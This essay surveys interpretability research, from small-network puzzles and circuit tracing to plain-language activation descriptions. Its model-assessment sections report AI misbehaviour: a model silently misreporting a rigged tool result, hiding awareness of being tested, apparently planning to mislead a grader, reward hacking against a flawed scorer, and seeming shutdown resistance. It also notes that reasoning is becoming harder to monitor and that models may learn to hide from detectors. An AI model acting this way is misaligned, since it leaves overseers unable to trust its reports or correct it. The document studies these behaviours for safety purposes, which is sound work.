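The 432-weight network also remains unexplained by an easier standard, since nobody has given a short account of what each of its 16 units does and confirmed it by changing the units. Interpretability researchers often disagree about how much explanation is enough. *thoughts about the mechanistic interpretability challenge 2* describes an earlier puzzle in which solvers had to find the secret rule a small transformer had learned. The organizer marked it solved, but with an asterisk, because the solvers had not written the rule as pseudocode.

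Some networks may also be impossible to explain from their weights. A researcher at ARC points out that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method of reading its code reveals more than running it would. If somebody scrambled a network this way, full access to its weights would not help explain it.

This is a worst case, because ordinary training does not scramble networks on purpose. ARC's proposed solution is to record each piece of structure as it forms during training. The record would supply information that is hard or impossible to recover from the finished weights, even though those weights fully determine the network's behaviour. The same researcher admits that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using such structure to improve estimates.

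### Different methods for modular addition

The best-known success with small networks met a weaker standard. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how an ordinary small transformer does modular addition, the remainder task that Li gave to networks with restricted weights. In this task numbers wrap around as on a clock, where five hours after 9 is 2. The transformer places each number on several circles and combines the angles. As evidence, the team found the corresponding waves in the weights. The network performed just as well when they removed everything except the waves from parts of its calculation, but removing the waves ruined its performance.

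This is a good explanation by most standards. It is short, and it correctly predicted what would happen when the team removed parts of the calculation. But it does not show how to deduce the network's exact accuracy from the weights. ARC mentions work on modular addition as an earlier attempt at full understanding, and does not think the field is close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks.

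The explanation also does not apply to every network that learns the task. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, also in 2023, found that some networks use a different method, which they called the pizza algorithm, instead of the original clock algorithm. Both start by placing the numbers on a circle. On an ordinary clock face, the clock algorithm rotates by 9 hours and then by 5, ending at 2. The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between 9 and 5, which lies in the direction of 7, and doubles that angle to get 14, which is 2 on the clock. It works badly when the numbers are nearly opposite each other, because the halfway point is then close to the centre and hardly has a direction. A network can make up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

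Changes to the network's design affected which algorithm it learned, and some networks used several in parallel. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that the clock and pizza algorithms are both versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

Other tasks also allow several solutions. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied thousands of networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks and found that equally successful ones can work very differently inside. In such cases, researchers can't infer the method from the task and have to look inside each network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a way to test whether two networks share an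 interpretation without first identifying it.

### Many explanations for one network

A single network may have more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly.

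Méloux and colleagues then tried to describe what each unit in these circuits does, using only simple logic gates. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when only one is on, and 2 when both are on. The unit computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if the cutoff is 1.5. Both descriptions match the unit's activations. They found an average of about 536 consistent descriptions per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

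They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where each could be running. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then checked whether the outputs changed in the same way. Both algorithms had matches that passed this test perfectly, 159 in total.

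As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had fewer parts available for each gate. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

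Some of these explanations are easy to dismiss, because a circuit that works on its own may not be the one the full network relies on. The labels may also not suit the units. The unit in the example counts how many inputs are on, and "OR" and "AND" each leave out part of that. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of a network's internal states, with a justification for any part left out. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough.

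The fly models with identical wiring also reached several different solutions, but this was because their unknown values differed, so a recording from one T4c cell could rule out the wrong models. The XOR network had no unknown values. Its weights determined every activation and the result of any change to the network, yet more than one explanation passed the tests that Méloux and colleagues applied.

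Having several explanations for the same network may not matter much if they all predict equally well. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results. It matters more when two explanations predict different results from a change to the network. With full access, researchers can make that change and see which explanation is wrong.

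### Reading weights as text

In November 2026, researchers at MIT led by Rikiya Takehi reported that a language model, GPT-6 Astra, could read the weights of small networks as text and identify what the networks did. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarizes the first experiment, in which Astra, without tools or a list of options, correctly named the games that four networks had learned to play. If language models can do this in general, complete weights may be closer to an explanation than they look to people.

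In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, to say what kinds of images neural networks had learned to classify. Each network had about 125,000 weights. Claude saw every weight as text, rounded to three decimal places, but could not use a calculator or run the network.

| What the network had learned | Claude's answer | Claude's confidence |
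|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a standard set of photos of animals and vehicles | CIFAR-10 | 90–92% |
| CIFAR-10, with the outputs reordered | CIFAR-10, but with the wrong class names | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, with the weights shuffled afterwards | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Japanese characters | MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits | 80–85% |
| Photos of cats and dogs | Right once, wrong once | 30–35% |
| Photos of fast food | CIFAR-10 | 45–60% |
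| Satellite images | CIFAR-10 animals | 70% |

The reordered network is the most informative case. In the standard order, CIFAR-10's vehicles are outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed moved them to 2, 4, 5 and 7 without affecting the network's accuracy. Claude correctly grouped those four outputs together, so it had found real structure in the weights. But it named the classes according to the standard order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. For example, it labeled the outputs for cars and trucks as deer and horses.

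Claude made a similar mistake with the satellite network, which was 99.57% accurate. Claude found a feature that favoured one output and described the feature as dark green. The feature did respond to green, most strongly in images of trees, but Claude concluded that the output meant "frog".

Claude was better at calculations involving only a few weights. For example, it worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates. It said in its answers that it had looked closely at the first and last layers and only sampled the ones between. Ahmed concludes that Claude combined accurate local arithmetic with guesses based on familiar datasets, and did not follow signals through the network.

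Most of these tests were run only once, and Ahmed did not ask Claude to calculate a network's output for a given image. Following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be too much for any reader.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, Alan Turing Institute, 2026) reports repeating some of the MIT experiments. Astra and Claude each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the team shuffled the weights. Most of the evidence, however, was in the first layer, whose weights show where each kind of object appears on the game board, and a person can see much the same in a simple heat map.

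The team then trained networks on three games of its own. In one, a version of Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing for a turn. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. Across the three games, it recovered the layouts but mostly missed how they worked.

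Networks that Astra had written were much easier to read. It wrote one for the game Breakout by choosing the weights directly, without training, and only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights to Astra and Claude, which could analyse them with Python but not run the network. Each produced a short program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Two units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

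The complete weights were enough to explain this network fully because Astra had translated a simple plan into them. Training provides no such plan, and the team does not report an equally complete translation of a trained network.

The ability to calculate also makes a large difference. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model to read weights and asked it to work out, in a single pass, the output of part of a small transformer. The model's accuracy stalled at about 45%, which it could have reached by using only the input and ignoring that part's weights.

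In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave Astra the weights of networks that predicted deaths among simulated patients. Each network had learned either one hidden relationship, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high, or none. Without tools, Astra found the relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights it became unreliable, finding the relationship between two laboratory values in only one of three attempts. When it could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights.

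In some of those runs, Astra could not see the weights and could only query the network for predictions, yet it did just as well. Liu and Yang were asking what each network had learned to predict, and enough well-chosen experiments can answer that without the weights. They did not test whether the weights help in finding out how a network arrives at its predictions.

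## What full access has explained in language models

A large language model has billions of weights, so researchers rarely start by reading them. More often they choose one input, record the activations it produces and trace how those led to the output. Anthropic published the best known method of this kind, circuit tracing, in March 2025 and tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models.

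### How circuit tracing works

Language models alternate attention layers, which move information between words, with MLP layers, which process the information at each word. MLP units often respond to several unrelated things, so in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network, a transcoder, to do the MLP layers' work using features instead. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model.

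The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at any one word. Replacement models built from transcoders are far from exact copies. In a test on a smaller model, the replacement's top choice for the next word matched the original's about half the time. The test included only cases where the original's top choice was correct but had a probability below 80%.

To study one prompt, the team therefore corrects the replacement model until it matches the original exactly on that prompt. They copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others, and hold them fixed. They also add error terms to supply whatever part of the original's activations the features fail to reproduce.

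With attention fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 into a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so it contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature adds 1.2 and an error term subtracts 0.2, the total is 3. The "Austin" feature then becomes active if its threshold is below 3.

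An attribution graph is a diagram of all these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the least influential parts. This pruning typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers group those with similar meanings by hand.

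The graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer as the original through different computations. The last step is therefore to strengthen or suppress the features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". Haiku could have first identified the state as Texas, or memorized the answer from a similar sentence.

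In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features then both promoted "Austin". "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin", so the model appears to have used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

When the team suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

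In the most convincing test, the team swapped the features for one state with those for another. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the original Dallas prompt and switched on the "California" ones, the model output "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

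This explains one answer, but a person would have guessed roughly the same explanation. The team's finding about rhyme is harder to guess. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, although the team had expected the model to choose its rhyme at the end of that line. When the team suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

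### What the 2025 method left out

Lindsey and colleagues, who built the attribution graph method, informally estimated that it gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

A large gap in the graphs was that they took attention patterns as given, so they could not explain why the model attended to one word and not another. For example, when asked in a multiple-choice question what year the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that the model chose B because a feature marked B as the correct answer, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an account of attention patterns to the graphs.

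Error terms were another problem, because nobody can interpret them. When a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so the team could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive features, though a feature's inactivity can matter. Haiku, for example, has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active unless features for a familiar name suppress them.

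The team also found that they had mislabelled several addition features. They could check these labels unusually thoroughly by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and seeing exactly when each feature was active. One feature that they had taken to represent totals ending in 5 actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Features related to refusing requests can't be checked this way, because nobody can run every possible case.

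The replacement model also has feature-to-feature weights that are the same for every prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues call these an estimate of its "connectome". Unlike a retinal connectome, it includes signs and magnitudes, and many of its parts have labels. Some connections can be interpreted, such as those to features for totals ending in 5 from the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. But the team found most of the connections hard to understand, partly because of interference between features and partly because the weights leave out what attention does.

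Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, describes replications and extensions of the method by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations.

### Single units reconsidered

In the 2025 comparison, transcoder features did much better than the model's own units on every measure. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the units in MLP layers form as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features do, and they trace circuits through the units directly.

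Part of the change comes from asking what a unit adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a unit that is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the unit promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

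Work from the AI company Goodfire goes further. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that units are sparse, that short descriptions fit them, and that their activity is predictable. In an accompanying essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata writes that researchers can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of weights. Cammarata helped write the 2020 paper that made the unit for cat faces and car fronts famous, and now thinks the field misread that evidence. Cammarata argues that design flaws overloaded the later layers of InceptionV1, and that weak tools made them look worse. Almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

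Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, superposition is a smaller obstacle than most researchers believed, and some of the early difficulty came from the particular networks and tools they used. Even with readable units, researchers would still need to explain how a great many of them combine to produce an answer. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many units, although most of those units represent concepts related to the fact.

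### Descriptions in plain language

Other recent methods turn activations directly into text, without first cataloguing the network's components. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) motivates this approach by noting that the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are complex and still have to be interpreted.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation (here, the full list of numbers at one layer and one word) and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second produces a reconstruction of the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about the activation.

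The team measures accuracy as the share of variance explained. If guessing the average activation every time gives a mean squared error of 10 and the reconstructions give 3, the method has explained 0.7 of the variance. The finished versions reached 0.6 to 0.8, up from 0.3 to 0.4 at the start of this training.

That score does not show that the text is true. Training would reward a private code just as well, so the team tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Yet the descriptions contain false statements about the input at a substantial rate, which more training did not reduce. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. Broad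 themes were more reliable than details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

The team also repeated the rhyming experiment on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited it to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the results were odd.

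This kind of description covers what an activation contains, but not how the weights produced it or how later layers use it. It is therefore closer to a translated recording than to a circuit diagram. The team checked its descriptions against the text the model had read, but nobody can check a statement about what the model "suspects" this way.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a simpler readout. It finds the words that an intermediate activation tends to make the model output, based on the average effect of small changes to activations across many texts. According to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which relays Anthropic's research feed, the July 2026 paper found that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, alongside much more automatic processing. If so, methods that read out concepts in words may miss most of the model's processing.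 Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, which they present as an early result.

### Model assessments

Anthropic used the plain-language method while assessing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the other language long before the reply began, as though the model had taken the user for a foreign speaker. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

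In another test, the team rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the misreported result, so the team concluded that the model had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive.

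The method also helps detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, which would make the test less informative. The team looked for signs of this in descriptions from 16 sets of tests and found them in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of the sets. In seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it was being tested. As a check, the team examined 50 ordinary coding sessions and found the same signs in two, both of which were about designing tests. The measure is rough, and in a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, it detected less awareness than the model openly expressed. During the assessment of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how to mislead a grader, although its written output did not mention a grader.

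Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now also investigates incidents in which models misbehaved. Lindsey expects this work to become more necessary as models' written reasoning reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

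Outside organizations are also gaining access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four groups that will assess its models from within the company, each with its own agreed scope. Two of the groups, Goodfire and Transluce, develop tools for studying the insides of models.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree about what their goal should be. Ambitious interpretability aims to reverse engineer a whole network. Pragmatic interpretability aims to build tools that do a particular job better than simpler methods.

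Neel Nanda, who worked out how a small transformer does modular addition, now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and is the best known advocate of the pragmatic approach. In March 2025 the team reported testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The simple baseline was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations using weights learned from labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt it had not been trained on. Detectors built from sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, and the team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

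In December 2025, Nanda argued that full reverse engineering had progressed slowly and might not arrive in time to be useful, but that partial understanding could already help. He therefore recommended that researchers choose a task with a measurable result and try the simplest method first. Simple methods were enough when one of Google's models seemed to resist being shut down. Members of his team read its written reasoning, varied its instructions and concluded that the behaviour came from confusion about which instruction took priority.

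Later results also show why baselines matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out why a model behaved oddly. Other researchers had trained the model to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers. Agents with plain-language descriptions could find the cause without seeing any training data, and sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the model had learned about those flaws from invented documents in its early training data. When agents could search that data, an ordinary text search worked well and the descriptions added nothing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

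*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by contrast, argues for trying to understand how networks work. Its author, a researcher at OpenAI, compares this understanding to a debugger, which shows what a program is doing at each step so that the programmer doesn't have to add print statements and guess. The essay also argues that future systems will differ from current ones, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail. One commenter adds that training a model to satisfy a detector may teach it to hide from the detector, and that methods based on deeper understanding might be harder to fool.

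The essay compares two circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model using more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLP layers. The sparse models described earlier perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. The comparison overstates the progress, because researchers trained the sparse models to be easy to read.

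A sceptical commenter doubts that the goal is attainable. The commenter argues that being certain of the answer to one question about a model requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which requires knowing the whole model. The commenter also asks what would still separate the ambitious side from the pragmatic side if the ambitious side settled for answers that are only more reliable.

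The pragmatic side considers the work on replies in Russian a success because it led to the faulty training data faster than guessing would have. The ambitious side would point out that nobody has explained how the model inferred the user's language from slight cues in an English prompt. One test the essay proposes is to describe when each feature is active, replace the real activations with the ones the descriptions predict, and see whether the model still works as well. According to the essay, every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise.

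The statement that interpretability "still struggles" is true by the ambitious standard but too pessimistic by the pragmatic one. Anthropic's team has moved towards the pragmatic standard. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, but over the past year has shifted substantially towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

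In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) favour a different kind of explanation. They see the main obstacle as complexity, not opacity. They want a theory of training that predicts overall quantities, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Such a theory might predict how well a model will perform, but it would not explain why the model produced a particular word. They expect it to support mechanistic interpretability rather than replace it.

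### Olah's 2026 keynote

In March 2026, Olah gave a keynote by video link to the neuroscience conference Cosyne in Lisbon and asked the organizers not to post the recording, so the best available account is an attendee's essay, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026).

According to the attendee, Olah told the audience that language models are easier to study than brains, and that if researchers cannot figure out the models, they probably cannot figure out the brain either. Olah had made the first point in the 2021 essay, but had expected patience to be enough and had not allowed for failure in the same way. Five years later Olah was asking neuroscientists for help, though that may reflect urgency as much as doubt, because Olah also said that people had two to three years to influence how AI turns out.

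The attendee agreed that the models are easier to study but thought the audience received the talk badly, reporting that they applauded a hostile question. The attendee thinks one reason is that many of the scientists who wanted to study intelligence in general have already left for AI, while those who stayed want to understand animals. The essay also lists famous questions about method, with the answer "no" for whether a biologist could understand a radio or a neuroscientist could understand a microprocessor, and "Maybe?" for whether a neuroscientist could understand a chatbot.
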